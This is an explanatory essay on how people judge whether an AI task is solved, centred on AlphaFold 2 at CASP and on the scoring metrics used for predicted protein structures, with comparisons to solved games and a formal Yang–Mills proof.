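# Capability thresholds and how to judge whether an AI task is solved

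## What it means to call a scientific task solved

On 30 November 2020 DeepMind, Alphabet's artificial-intelligence laboratory, announced that its program AlphaFold 2 could compute a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, a problem biologists had worked on for about fifty years. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), described the program as a solution to a "grand challenge" and cited the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) as its authority. CASP is a blind test held every two years, and AlphaFold 2 had just finished far ahead of about a hundred other teams in it.

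John Moult, the University of Maryland biologist who co-founded CASP and chairs it, chose his words more carefully. "In some sense the problem is solved," he said. In his closing remarks to that year's CASP conference he said "largely solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to judge the entries, report in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that he limited the claim to single protein chains. "Largely" means that the program fails on some proteins. The limit to single chains narrows the task, since many proteins work while bound to others. "In some sense" leaves it unclear which problem he meant. Not everyone accepted even this qualified claim. Within two days, the structural biologist Stephen Curry had published a blog post titled *No, DeepMind has not solved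 protein folding* (2020).

Observers now describe tasks in many fields as solved by AI. Performance usually improves by degrees, as when a weather forecast becomes slightly more accurate or a predicted molecule slightly closer to the real one, so people have to decide when a task is solved. A capability threshold is the level of performance at which they count a task as done or credit an AI model with an ability. Protein structure prediction is an unusually good case for studying how people make this judgment, because CASP has run blind tests in the field since 1994.

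### Proteins and their structures

Proteins carry out most of the functions of a living cell, such as digesting food, carrying oxygen, copying DNA and recognising viruses. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. A typical chain has a few hundred residues, and their order is the protein's sequence. Once the cell has made them, most chains fold into a compact, characteristic shape. This shape is the protein's structure, which Sansom defines in *Changing the game in protein structure prediction* as the molecule's overall form and the position of each of its atoms in space.

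A protein's shape matters because proteins work by fitting together with other molecules. An enzyme has a pocket that holds a particular molecule in the right position to react, an antibody fits a patch on the surface of a virus, and many drugs work by lodging in a pocket and blocking it. A biologist who knows a protein's structure can often make a good guess at what it does and how to interfere with it.

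Experimenters have three main ways to find a protein's structure. In X-ray crystallography, they crystallise a vast number of copies of the protein, fire X-rays through the crystal and infer the arrangement of atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. The pattern gives only part of the information they need, so they often have to start from a decent guess at the structure. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), they put the protein in a strong magnetic field and infer which atoms lie near one another. In cryo-electron microscopy, they flash-freeze the protein, image many thousands of copies with an electron beam and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. All three involve a lot of trial and error. As DeepMind noted, a single structure can take years of work on equipment that costs millions of dollars, and some important proteins, such as those in cell membranes, are very hard to crystallise.

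Sequences are cheaper to obtain than structures because biologists can read them off from genes. By late 2020 the main public database of sequences held about 180 million entries, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, held about 170,000. That is roughly one structure for every thousand sequences, which is why researchers wanted to compute structures. The "fifty years" run from 1972, when the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his Nobel speech that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. If he was right, the databases already contained the information needed to work out the structures, but doing so was hard. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical protein could take up 10<sup>300</sup> different arrangements, so checking them one at a time would take longer than the age of the universe.

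### How CASP tests predictions

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress on the problem, but biologists who tried the methods on real cases were disappointed. Lupas and colleagues explain that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", meaning that the researchers had predicted structures they already knew. This can happen without dishonesty, because someone who can see the right answer will tend to keep adjusting a method until it produces that answer.

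Moult and a colleague, Krzysztof Fidelis, set up CASP in 1994 to close off that possibility. CASP's own description of its 2026 round, the seventeenth, shows how the procedure works today:

1. Crystallographers and other experimenters tell the organisers about structures that they expect to finish and publish soon. In some cases they have not finished the experiment.
2. The organisers release the sequence and hold back the structure. The molecule is now a "target". In 2026 they released targets from late April to the end of July.
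3. Research groups, and automatic servers with a much shorter deadline, submit their predicted coordinates. Anyone may register. The 2024 round drew over 100 groups, who sent in more than 120,000 models for over 150 targets.
4. As the experimental structures come in, the organisers pass them with the predictions to independent assessors, who compare the two. An assessor may not compete in the part of the test that he or she judges, and contestants may not contact the assessors directly.
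5. The organisers publish all predictions and scores shortly before a conference, where the groups with the most accurate models and the most interesting methods present their work. A group that has not filed a description of its method gets no talk.

The test is blind on both sides, since contestants do not know the answers and assessors see group numbers instead of names. In August 2020, the assessors were looking at astonishingly good models from "group 427", later revealed to be DeepMind. One assessor, Nick Grishin, remarked that the group was either close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data for a receptor protein but had failed for almost a decade to determine its structure, because it lacked a good enough starting guess. The organisers made this protein a target to check group 427's work, since nobody knew the structure and it could not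 have been leaked. With group 427's models, the laboratory readily solved it. Models from other groups had the right overall shape but differed from the true structure in too many places to help.

CASP gives very good grounds for believing that a prediction was made without knowledge of the answer, and a fair measure of how close it came. Its rules contain no pass mark. Assessors may add new measures from one round to the next, though where possible they also apply the old ones so that readers can see the effect of the change. People judge afterwards whether the measured closeness is enough to call the task solved.

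### Where "solved" has a strict meaning

Other fields have defined "solved" precisely. For two-player games without chance or hidden information, such as chess or checkers, computer scientists distinguish three grades of solution, which Victor Allis set out in his 1994 doctoral thesis. All three are based on the game's value, which is the result (win, loss or draw) if both sides play perfectly from the opening position.

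A game is ultra-weakly solved once somebody has proved its outcome under perfect play, even if the proof doesn't show how to play. Hex is the standard example. It cannot end in a draw, and an extra piece on the board never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any move, then follow that strategy as if playing second, and win, which is a contradiction. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the proof doesn't show what it is.

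A game is weakly solved when the result of perfect play from the opening position is known and there is a practical method that guarantees at least that result against any opponent. It is strongly solved when there is such a method for every legal position, including positions that arise only through mistakes. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is strongly solved.

Checkers is weakly solved. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible positions. They first worked out the exact result of all positions with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached positions in that database. They could skip most positions because proving that a side can hold the draw requires only one sound reply to each move the opponent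 might make. Their program Chinook had won the man–machine world title in 1994, and no checkers player would have doubted that it played superbly, but nobody could say the game was solved until the proof thirteen years later.

Mathematics is stricter still, because a proof covers all cases at once. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* illustrates this with even numbers. Anyone can add a few pairs and notice that the sum is always even, but only a proof shows why it must be. Researchers can now write proofs in a formal language such as Lean and have a computer check each step, which seems to leave nothing to dispute.

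Yang–Mills theory is a family of equations that physicists use to describe forces including the strong nuclear force. Its predictions agree very well with experiment, but for decades nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description by Jaffe and Witten, requires a proof that the theory exists and that it has a "mass gap". This means that there is a fixed energy Δ, greater than zero, such that no state of the theory has an energy between zero (that of empty space) and Δ. A theory with this gap contains no massless particles, and the gap is needed to explain why the nuclear force has such a short range.

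On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the formal version runs to about a million lines of Lean and that a committee of five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November. The second part, the mass gap, remains unproved. Edward Witten, who co-wrote the problem description, called the proof a "very important milestone" and guessed that the mass gap is still a long way off. Whether Yang–Mills counts as solved therefore depends on which part is meant.

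Even the finished half required judgment. In the committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain that the computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI first offered a formal theorem that was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

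The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), still denies that OpenAI has solved half of the prize problem. He quotes a passage in which Arthur Jaffe and Witten, who wrote the problem description, rule out existence proofs that show a series of approximations has some limit without establishing enough about that limit. He repeated the objection in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), after the committee had published the rest of OpenAI's material. Jaffe sat on the committee, which gives its judgment some weight. But the committee and Woit may be answering different questions. The committee asked whether the theory in the proof exists and is Yang–Mills theory, while Woit asks whether the prize's wording demands more than that, so his objection could be right even if the proof contains no errors.

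The institute applies yet another standard for the prize. It will consider an award only after a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and then survived two years of scrutiny, according to Port's commentary for Estonian public broadcasting, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*.

### Five choices inside the verdict

In checkers and in mathematics, people can disagree about what the task was, but once they settle that, they have nothing further to decide. The answer is right or wrong, so they don't need a score or a threshold. They can check the proof by logic, without trusting a measurement. The proof also covers every case, so the result doesn't depend on whether a set of examples was typical.

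An empirical task has none of these advantages. Anyone who calls one solved has made five choices, knowingly or not, and the November 2020 claim involved all five.

| Choice | What somebody has to decide | In the claim of November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The task as stated | What the method receives and what it must produce | In: the sequence of a protein, plus databases of other sequences and known structures. Out: one fixed three-dimensional shape |
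| The score | How to turn the comparison between prediction and truth into a number | GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many residues lie close to their true positions |
| The reference | What counts as the truth | The structure that experimenters found, with whatever errors it contains |
| The threshold | What score is good enough | About 90, which Moult described as informally comparable with experiment; AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4 |
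| The cases tested | Which examples stand in for all the rest | Proteins whose structures experimenters were finishing around 2020 and agreed to hand over |

A different choice in any row can reverse the verdict even if the program stays the same. The last row is easy to overlook. For the 2026 round, CASP's organisers asked experimenters for viral proteins, membrane proteins, very large proteins and antibodies bound to their targets, because they saw weaknesses in current methods in these areas. A program could do worse on that set than on the 2020 one without having become less capable.

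The first row has caused the most argument. Lupas and colleagues ask whether DeepMind has solved the protein folding problem. They say it can predict the shape of most proteins from their sequences, as long as the program can consult the databases and the protein is one that folds. They say it has not solved the rest of what a sequence determines, including the path by which the chain folds and the partners it will bind.

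## Which protein problem was solved

Biologists were using "the protein folding problem" as a name for several different questions long before AlphaFold 2. Dill and MacCallum (2012) described three in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*. The folding code is the question of which forces, among the residues and between them and the surrounding water, make a given sequence settle into one shape rather than another. The folding mechanism is the question of how a chain reaches that shape so quickly, in microseconds for some proteins, when it could take up so many others. Structure prediction is the practical question of whether a computer program can work out the final shape from the sequence.

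Solving one of these problems can leave the others open. By 2012 researchers had a good general answer to Levinthal's puzzle about the astronomical number of possible arrangements. A chain moves at random, but most of its steps lead slightly downhill in energy, and there are far fewer compact, low-energy shapes than loose, high-energy ones, so its options narrow as it goes and it doesn't have to try every arrangement. This picture, which biophysicists draw as a funnel, explains why folding can be fast, but it had not helped anyone write a better search program, and Dill and MacCallum still wanted a theory that would predict a particular protein's folding route and speed. A program could also give the right final shape for every protein without showing biologists how the chain got there. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, compare such a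 program to a powerful new experimental technique.

Dill and MacCallum thought people should stop asking whether the protein folding problem was solved, because it had become a field of research in which new questions keep arising. That seems right for folding as a whole, but structure prediction alone is narrow enough for the question to have an answer. In their journal article on AlphaFold 2, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, DeepMind's Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) claimed to have worked only on "the structure prediction component" of the folding problem.

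### Five tasks with one name

Even structure prediction is more than one task. In the week after the announcement, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who builds prediction programs, wrote a blog post called *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). It lists five problems that people were calling "protein folding", and AlphaFold 2 had addressed two of them.

| Task | AlphaFold 2 in 2020 | What it worked from |
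|---|---|---|
| The shape of one domain (a stretch of chain that folds into a compact unit more or less by itself) | Right in most cases | The sequence, related sequences and, where there were any, known structures of relatives |
| The shape of a whole chain, which may have several domains | Right in most cases, with some doubt about how the domains sit relative to one another | The same |
| The shape of a complex of several molecules | Not attempted | One chain at a time, without its partners |
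| The main alternative shapes of one protein | Not attempted, though its five models for a target sometimes differed in flexible regions | The same as for a whole chain, with nothing about conditions in the cell |
| The path by which a chain folds | Not attempted | Nothing about the process |

Chains and complexes can't always be separated cleanly, because the shape of some chains depends on their neighbours. One target in the 2020 round came from a bacterial flagellum, the whip-like tail that bacteria swim with. It belongs to an assembly of 52 chains in which part of one chain takes the place of the matching part in the next. Even the best model scored badly. The CASP organisers did not count this as a computational failure, because they had not told contestants about the assembly (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction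 (CASP)*). That is fair to the contestants, but a biologist studying flagella would still have had the wrong shape.

Perrakis and Sixma (2021), in *AI revolutions in biology*, point out that AlphaFold 2 correctly predicts the shape of a chain of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. It does this without the iron-bearing haem group or the partner chains, even though a real chain needs both to fold.

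It would be easiest to give AlphaFold 2 too much credit for predicting the path by which a protein folds. Jumper and colleagues extracted 192 intermediate structures from the successive stages of a single prediction. These are the program's drafts, although they look like a film of a protein folding when played in order. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) compared the pathways implied by eight prediction methods, including AlphaFold 2, with experimental data on how proteins fold. The pathways held some information, but they did worse than a trivial classifier that ignores the sequence and uses features such as chain length.

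### One sequence or a whole family

AlphaFold 2 searches its databases for related sequences from many organisms and lines them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. It can also use the known structures of related proteins as templates. A protein in a cell folds without this information, so some scientists think that a true solution should not need it either. Bouatta and colleagues raise the practical concern that a program that predicts from protein families may miss the effect of a single mutation, and may struggle with proteins that have few relatives or were designed by people.

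Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind found that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and that going beyond about 100 adds little. Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at the hardest targets in three rounds of CASP. In 2016 and 2018 the best models were clearly worse when alignments had few sequences, but in 2020 they were not. These results partly conflict, but DeepMind tested thousands of chains and CASP far fewer, so the drop is probably real. It is also uneven, since some proteins with no known relatives were still predicted accurately.

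AlQuraishi had worked for over a decade on the single-sequence version, which he calls the "pure" problem. He nevertheless concluded that few people outside the field would now care about it, much as mathematicians care less about the second proof of a theorem. The problem may matter more than that, because an invented protein has no evolutionary relatives to align it with. In the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, the doctoral student Carlos Outeiral named protein design, mutated sequences and antibodies as cases where the alignment might contain too few sequences or too little information to help. He called AlphaFold 2 a general solution to structure prediction, but not yet a universal one.

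### Anfinsen's assumption

Predicting a protein's structure makes sense only if the protein has a single structure. The reason to think it does comes from Anfinsen's 1961 refolding experiment, which he generalised into the thermodynamic hypothesis. Free energy combines energy and disorder, and molecules at a steady temperature tend to minimise it. Anfinsen proposed that under the conditions inside a living thing, each protein has one state with lower free energy than any other, and that this state is its structure. If he was right, every sequence has exactly one correct structure. If the minimum is also deep, that structure is rigid.

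Many proteins behave this way, and their ability to form crystals is good evidence of it, because a crystal needs vast numbers of copies in the same shape. But Bouatta and colleagues list several kinds of exception. Some proteins crystallise in more than one shape. Some of those involved when a virus fuses with a cell are not always in their lowest-energy state. Others, called intrinsically disordered proteins, never settle into a fixed shape. According to Dill and MacCallum, nearly half of all proteins in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi) contain large disordered regions.

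No single set of coordinates is correct for these proteins, so a task that asks for one fixed shape is ill-defined, and comparing a prediction with one reference structure is a poor test of accuracy. In the 2020 round, the best predictions for one target, whose structure came from NMR, scored very poorly. A later analysis found that the protein moves between shapes and that the predictions may match one of them, so it is hard to say whether the program failed. A better task would ask for the range of shapes and how often the protein takes each one, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that the field lacks the experimental data to judge such answers.

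Whether disordered proteins count against the claim that structure prediction is solved depends on who defines the problem. Dill and MacCallum included disorder in their 2012 list of unsolved problems. In *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last* (2022), Agard, Bowman and colleagues declared structure prediction solved and named the shapes of disordered proteins as a new frontier.

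Even a protein with a stable fold can change shape with its surroundings. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, where most structures come from crystals. Bouatta and colleagues therefore think the program is best regarded as predicting a protein's shape under conditions in which it would probably crystallise. Jumper and colleagues similarly describe it as producing the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This would explain the haemoglobin result, since the data bank shows the chain in its normal folded form and the program doesn't need information about what holds it there.

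For most of the cases tested, AlphaFold 2 solved roughly the problem of predicting what the archive's entry for a single chain would look like, given the chain's sequence and a reasonable number of related sequences. AlQuraishi gave a similar summary, crediting the program with getting within 3 to 4 Å (ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre) more than 90% of the time, for single chains that need no partners or attached molecules, and with the help of related sequences. He first described its predictions as lowest-energy structures, but later in the same post he said that "crystal structures" would be more accurate.

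### Solved science and unsolved engineering

AlQuraishi called the problem solved despite all those conditions because AlphaFold 2 had shown that there was a way to solve it. His judgment had little to do with how many cases the program could handle. He argues that in an engineering problem, competent people know what has to be done but not whether they have the resources to do it. In a scientific problem, nobody knows how to get from start to finish, so a solution may take a year or a century. Structure prediction was a scientific problem until 2020, and his own forecast two years earlier had been too late by most of a decade. In his view, AlphaFold 2 turned complexes, proteins with metals attached and chains with unnatural amino acids into engineering problems, some of which might take more work than the original one. He estimated that the field had solved 90% of the problem but done only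 10% of the work. He thought only the process of folding, and possibly the alternative shapes, still needed new science.

The view that a problem is solved once it has become engineering explains well why the result startled people who knew the field. But it changes "solved" from a claim about what a program can do today to a prediction about how the remaining work will go. A biologist who needed the structure of a complex in December 2020 could not get it from AlphaFold 2, even if only engineering remained. Game researchers would not say that someone had solved checkers if that person knew exactly how to finish the proof but lacked the computing time. A blind test also can't show that a problem has become engineering, because people learn that only later, when they see whether known methods solve the rest.

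AlQuraishi did make a checkable prediction, that going from single chains to complexes would be easier than reaching single chains had been. Early evidence supported him. In *Benchmarking AlphaFold for protein complex modeling reveals accuracy determinants*, Yin, Feng and colleagues (2022) got a nearly correct top-ranked model for 43% of 152 two-protein complexes, against 9% for the older method of fitting separate structures together. However, *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* describes antibodies bound to their targets as still difficult.

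He also has a fair point about corner cases. Requiring a program to handle every one of them would in effect rule out using the word "solved" outside mathematics. The CASP organisers dealt with this by naming the cases they meant. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call the problem solved "at least for single, ordered, proteins", a claim about present performance that readers can check against the scores. They also remark that the problem "as classically defined", which required only getting the overall fold right, had already been solved for most targets in the 2018 round.

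### Which objections are about the facts

Folding@home simulates the movements of proteins on volunteers' computers. In response to the announcement, its team praised AlphaFold 2's predictions but denied that it had solved protein folding, because it doesn't explain how proteins fold, how they move or how to design new ones. They compared solving protein folding to saving the world, in that neither stays done, and recalled a scientist whose colleague joked that he had solved it at least three times. The project works on the questions AlphaFold 2 left open, so its members had a reason to stress them. But they disputed none of the results, and Moult and AlQuraishi could have agreed with every factual statement in the post.

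A sharper exchange followed in early 2022, when two articles appeared within weeks of each other. Abbas Ourmazd and two colleagues titled theirs "Structural biology is solved – now what?", while Peter Moore and three colleagues wrote in *Science* that the folding problem was "not yet solved". The crystallographer John Helliwell contrasts the two articles in *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues*. The two groups disagreed less than their titles suggest. Ourmazd's group conceded that the new programs cannot predict from a protein's sequence what it does or how it does it. Moore's group stressed that one sequence can give varying structures, and Helliwell thought everyone agreed on that.

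Moore's group also held that a solution must derive structures from first principles, using the underlying physics and chemistry. No measurement of AlphaFold 2 could settle whether that is required, because a program that learned from examples would fail this test even if it returned a perfect structure for every protein in nature. Some people want a solution to include the folding process. The CASP organisers reply that a chain needs no special pathway, since falling energy guides it, and that biochemists have designed many proteins that fold, although nobody designed a route for them. That is a good reason to think a predictor can ignore the route, but it won't satisfy somebody who wants to know what the route is.

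Moore's group did, however, make a factual claim about accuracy. They said AlphaFold's best predictions were about as accurate as experimental structures at a coarse resolution of 4 Å. Helliwell tested this on an enzyme he had studied for his doctorate. He fitted the predicted structure of the human version to X-ray data from the sheep version at a much finer 2 Å, and the fit converged normally. He could even place a sulphate ion and water molecules that the prediction lacked. This shows that the prediction was an excellent starting point, but it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of the raw prediction, because fitting a model to data corrects its errors. Helliwell also tested only one enzyme, and the sheep structure dates from 1995, so DeepMind's training data may well have included it.

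Stephen Curry complained that drug designers need atoms placed to within about 0.3 Å. His complaint is also partly factual, but he is mostly setting a stricter threshold than Moult had in mind.

Lupas and colleagues dismiss two objections as semantics: that a solution should bring understanding, and that it should work from a single sequence. They seem right about the first objection. The second is also partly about what counts as a solution, but it implies that the program will do worse on proteins with few or no relatives, which anyone can test with a set of newly designed proteins.

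## How a predicted structure is scored

CASP's assessors compare a predicted protein structure with an experimental one, and both are lists of atom coordinates. The two sets of coordinates usually differ in origin and orientation, so a program first superposes them by sliding and turning the prediction, without bending it, until it lies over the experimental structure. The program then measures how far each residue is from its experimental position, usually using the alpha carbon (Cα), the backbone atom that carries the side chain, to represent the whole residue. A chain of 300 residues gives 300 distances, which a score reduces to one number.

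Two invented predictions for a protein of 100 residues show how much depends on the way a score combines the residues' distances from their true positions. Model A places 50 residues 0.5 Å from their true positions and the other 50 residues 20 Å away. Model B places every residue 3 Å away. For now, we assume a single fixed superposition, so these distances don't change.

### RMSD

The root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) was the main score in the first rounds of CASP. If d<sub>i</sub> is the error of residue i and the model has N residues, then

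RMSD = √[(d<sub>1</sub>² + d<sub>2</sub>² + … + d<sub>N</sub>²) / N]

Model A has an RMSD of 14.1 Å and Model B 3.0 Å, so B looks almost five times as good. RMSD is a distance, so it is easy to read, and biologists outside the field still quote it more than any other score. But RMSD squares the errors, which gives the largest ones nearly all the weight. The accurate half of Model A contributes less than 0.1% of the sum. Xu and Zhang (2010), in *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?*, point out that a tail or loop pointing the wrong way can produce a high RMSD even when the core is right. RMSD alone doesn't distinguish that case from a completely wrong shape.

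RMSD also leaves out any residue missing from the model. Deleting the bad half of Model A would lower its RMSD from 14.1 Å to 0.5 Å, although the model would then contain less information. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* (Studer, Robin and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors of single chains have largely abandoned RMSD because it is sensitive to outliers and to movements of whole domains.

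### GDT_TS and GDT_HA

CASP introduced the global distance test (GDT) in its fourth round. If P<sub>x</sub> is the percentage of the protein's residues within x Å of their true positions, then

GDT_TS = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

Models A and B both score 50. Half of Model A's residues pass all four distance cut-offs (1, 2, 4 and 8 Å) and the other half pass none, while all of Model B's residues fail at 1 and 2 Å and pass at 4 and 8 Å. Once an error exceeds 8 Å, making it larger doesn't lower the score further. A missing residue counts as failing all four cut-offs, so deleting the bad half of Model A would leave its score unchanged.

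The tie shows that GDT_TS doesn't distinguish a model that is half perfect from one that is mediocre throughout. Zhang and Skolnick (2004) note in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality* that GDT_TS also gives an error of 4.1 Å the same credit as one of 8 Å. A stricter version, GDT_HA (for "high accuracy"), uses cut-offs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Under GDT_HA, Model A still scores 50 if an error of exactly 0.5 Å counts as a pass, but Model B drops to 25.

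In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi gives a rough guide to GDT_TS levels:

| GDT_TS | Rough meaning |
|---|---|
| About 20 | What a random prediction gets |
| About 50 | The gross shape is right |
| About 70 | The path of the chain is accurate |
| Above 90 | The details are right too, including the side chains |

This is a useful guide to typical predictions, but it can mislead in individual cases. The score expected by chance depends on the length of the chain. Zhang and Skolnick found that a score of 40 is a significant match for a protein of 400 residues but close to random for one of 40. GDT_TS doesn't measure side chains, so the top row describes what usually accompanies a high score. SWISS-MODEL's *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test* notes that atoms other than the alpha carbons make up almost 90% of a model. Different patterns of error can also give the same high score. A model gets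 90 if 60% of its residues lie within 1 Å and the rest within 2 Å, or if 90% lie within 1 Å and the rest are more than 8 Å away.

### TM-score

Zhang and Skolnick designed the template modelling score (TM-score) to remove the effect of length and to avoid fixed cut-offs. For a protein of L residues,

TM-score = (1/L) × Σ 1 / [1 + (d<sub>i</sub>/d<sub>0</sub>)²], where d<sub>0</sub> = 1.24 × ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

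Each residue in the model adds to the sum. A perfectly placed residue adds one point, a residue with an error of d<sub>0</sub> adds half a point, and one very far from its correct position adds almost nothing. For 100 residues, d<sub>0</sub> is about 3.65 Å. In Model A, the good residues contribute 0.98 each and the bad ones 0.03, for a TM-score of 0.51. In Model B, every residue contributes 0.60, so the TM-score is also 0.60. Model B scores higher because residues with errors of a few ångströms still add substantially to a TM-score.

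The scale d<sub>0</sub> grows from 2.3 Å for a protein of 50 residues to 6.4 Å for one of 300. Random pairs of structures therefore score about 0.17 regardless of length, which makes scores for different proteins easier to compare. But the same error also lowers the score less in a longer chain. A model with every residue off by 3 Å would score 0.36 if the protein had 50 residues and 0.82 if it had 300.

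Xu and Zhang looked for the TM-score at which two proteins start to share a fold, meaning the same overall arrangement of the chain. They compared millions of pairs from two databases that classify proteins by fold, and found a sharp change around 0.5, above which most pairs shared a fold and below which most did not. About one in 1.8 million random matches would score 0.5 or more. By this standard, both invented models have the right fold, though Model A only just does.

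### Searching for the best superposition

For each cut-off, a GDT program tries many superpositions and keeps the one that brings the most residues within that distance, so the four percentages can come from four different superpositions. Zhang and Skolnick's program starts by superposing a short fragment of the model. It then superposes all the residues that are now within d<sub>0</sub>, and repeats this until the result stops changing. After trying fragments of several lengths all along the chain, it keeps the highest score. When Zhang and Skolnick ran the search about three times longer on 1,489 proteins, the score changed for only 6% of them, and always by less than 0.002.

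The choice of superposition matters a lot for Model A. Suppose its bad half has shifted 20 Å in one direction as a solid block. A program that minimises RMSD would move the whole model about 10 Å back. The RMSD would fall to around 10 Å, but neither half would be in the right place. A GDT or TM-score program would fit one half closely and treat the other as an outlier, so the accurate part would still look accurate.

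### lDDT

The local distance difference test (lDDT) needs no superposition, because it compares distances inside one structure with the same distances inside the other. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, describe the calculation:

1. List every pair of atoms less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure, leaving out pairs within a single residue.
2. Measure the same distances in the prediction. If either atom is missing, the pair fails.
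3. Find the share of pairs whose distance in the prediction is within 0.5 Å of the true distance. Do the same for tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four shares. The result runs from 0 to 1, though many people multiply it by 100.

Model A's lDDT depends on how the bad residues moved relative to one another, so it can't be calculated from the listed errors alone. If the 50 bad residues form a domain that has the right internal shape but sits in the wrong place, nearly all distances within each half of the protein are preserved, and only pairs that span the two halves fail. If those make up a tenth of all pairs, the lDDT is about 0.85. If the bad residues are scattered through the protein and displaced at random, only distances between two good residues are preserved, and the lDDT is about 0.25.

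Model B's errors must point in different directions, because superposition would have removed a shared 3 Å shift. The distance between two of its residues can therefore be wrong by up to 6 Å. If the directions were random, about 16% of distances would fall within the 0.5 Å threshold and 89% within the 4 Å threshold, and the lDDT would be a little under 0.5.

Moving domains are common in real proteins and can distort GDT_TS. CASP's assessors therefore divide targets into units by eye and score each one separately, but they sometimes disagree about where to divide them. Mariani and colleagues tested whether lDDT could work without this division, using predictions for multi-domain targets from CASP's ninth round. They scored each chain whole and compared the result with careful domain-by-domain scores. The squared correlation was 0.89 for lDDT and 0.58 for a score that relied on superposition.

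Because lDDT normally covers all atoms, it also detects faults that GDT cannot. Mariani and colleagues describe a prediction with an excellent backbone (GDT_HA of 81) that contained impossible bond lengths and colliding atoms. Its lDDT fell from 0.68 to 0.57 when they counted every distance involving the faulty parts as a failure.

lDDT is a poor measure of how a protein's domains sit relative to one another, which biologists sometimes want to know. A mirror image of a protein would also score well, since reflection doesn't change distances. Predictions of long, thin proteins can score well too easily because most of the pairs lDDT checks are near neighbours along the chain, and almost any prediction gets those right. Even a model with the wrong fold scores about 0.20.

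### Which model is better

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSD | 14.1 Å | 3.0 Å |
| GDT_TS | 50 | 50 |
| GDT_HA | 50 | 25 |
| TM-score | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| lDDT, roughly | 0.85 if the bad half is an intact domain, 0.25 if the errors are scattered | Just under 0.5 |

Which model is better depends on the job. A chemist designing a drug for a pocket in the accurate half of Model A could use that model, but Model B's errors of 3 Å would make it useless for this. A crystallographer who needs a starting guess would also prefer Model A, and could fit just the accurate half to the data. Anyone using Model A has to know which half is accurate. Model B would suit someone who wants to know the protein's overall shape or which known proteins it resembles.

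### Confidence estimates

Every score described so far requires the experimental structure, which a biologist using a prediction usually doesn't have. AlphaFold 2 therefore supplies an estimate of its own accuracy with each structure. This estimate, called pLDDT for "predicted lDDT", is the score from 0 to 100 that the program predicts each residue will get. CASP had previously asked contestants to estimate each residue's error in ångströms. *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16* (Fadini, Studer and Read, 2025) explains that those errors depended on the superposition and on how the assessors later divided the protein. CASP adopted pLDDT as its standard in the 2022 round. AlphaFold 3 gives a pLDDT value for every atom.

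According to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*, pLDDT values below 50 tend to mark disordered regions, and users should not trust the coordinates there. Like lDDT, pLDDT can miss errors in how domains are arranged. If Model A consisted of two well-predicted domains in the wrong arrangement, both could have a high pLDDT, and a user looking only at that number would get no warning.

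The 2024 round, CASP16, included a demanding test of such estimates. A team used MassiveFold to run AlphaFold 2 with many different settings, producing about 8,040 models for most targets. Contestants then had to pick the best five for each target without seeing the answer. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 24 single-chain targets on which the models varied widely in quality. Picking the model with the best AlphaFold 2 self-estimate gave an lDDT that was a median of about 0.02 below that of the best model available. The best independent methods fell about 0.05 short.

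That is good evidence that a user can rely on the program's choice for a single chain, but weaker evidence that the program can tell good models from slightly better ones. Fadini and colleagues note that for many targets a large share of the models were nearly alike, so a method could pick any of several hundred with almost no loss. A median also shows little about the worst failures.

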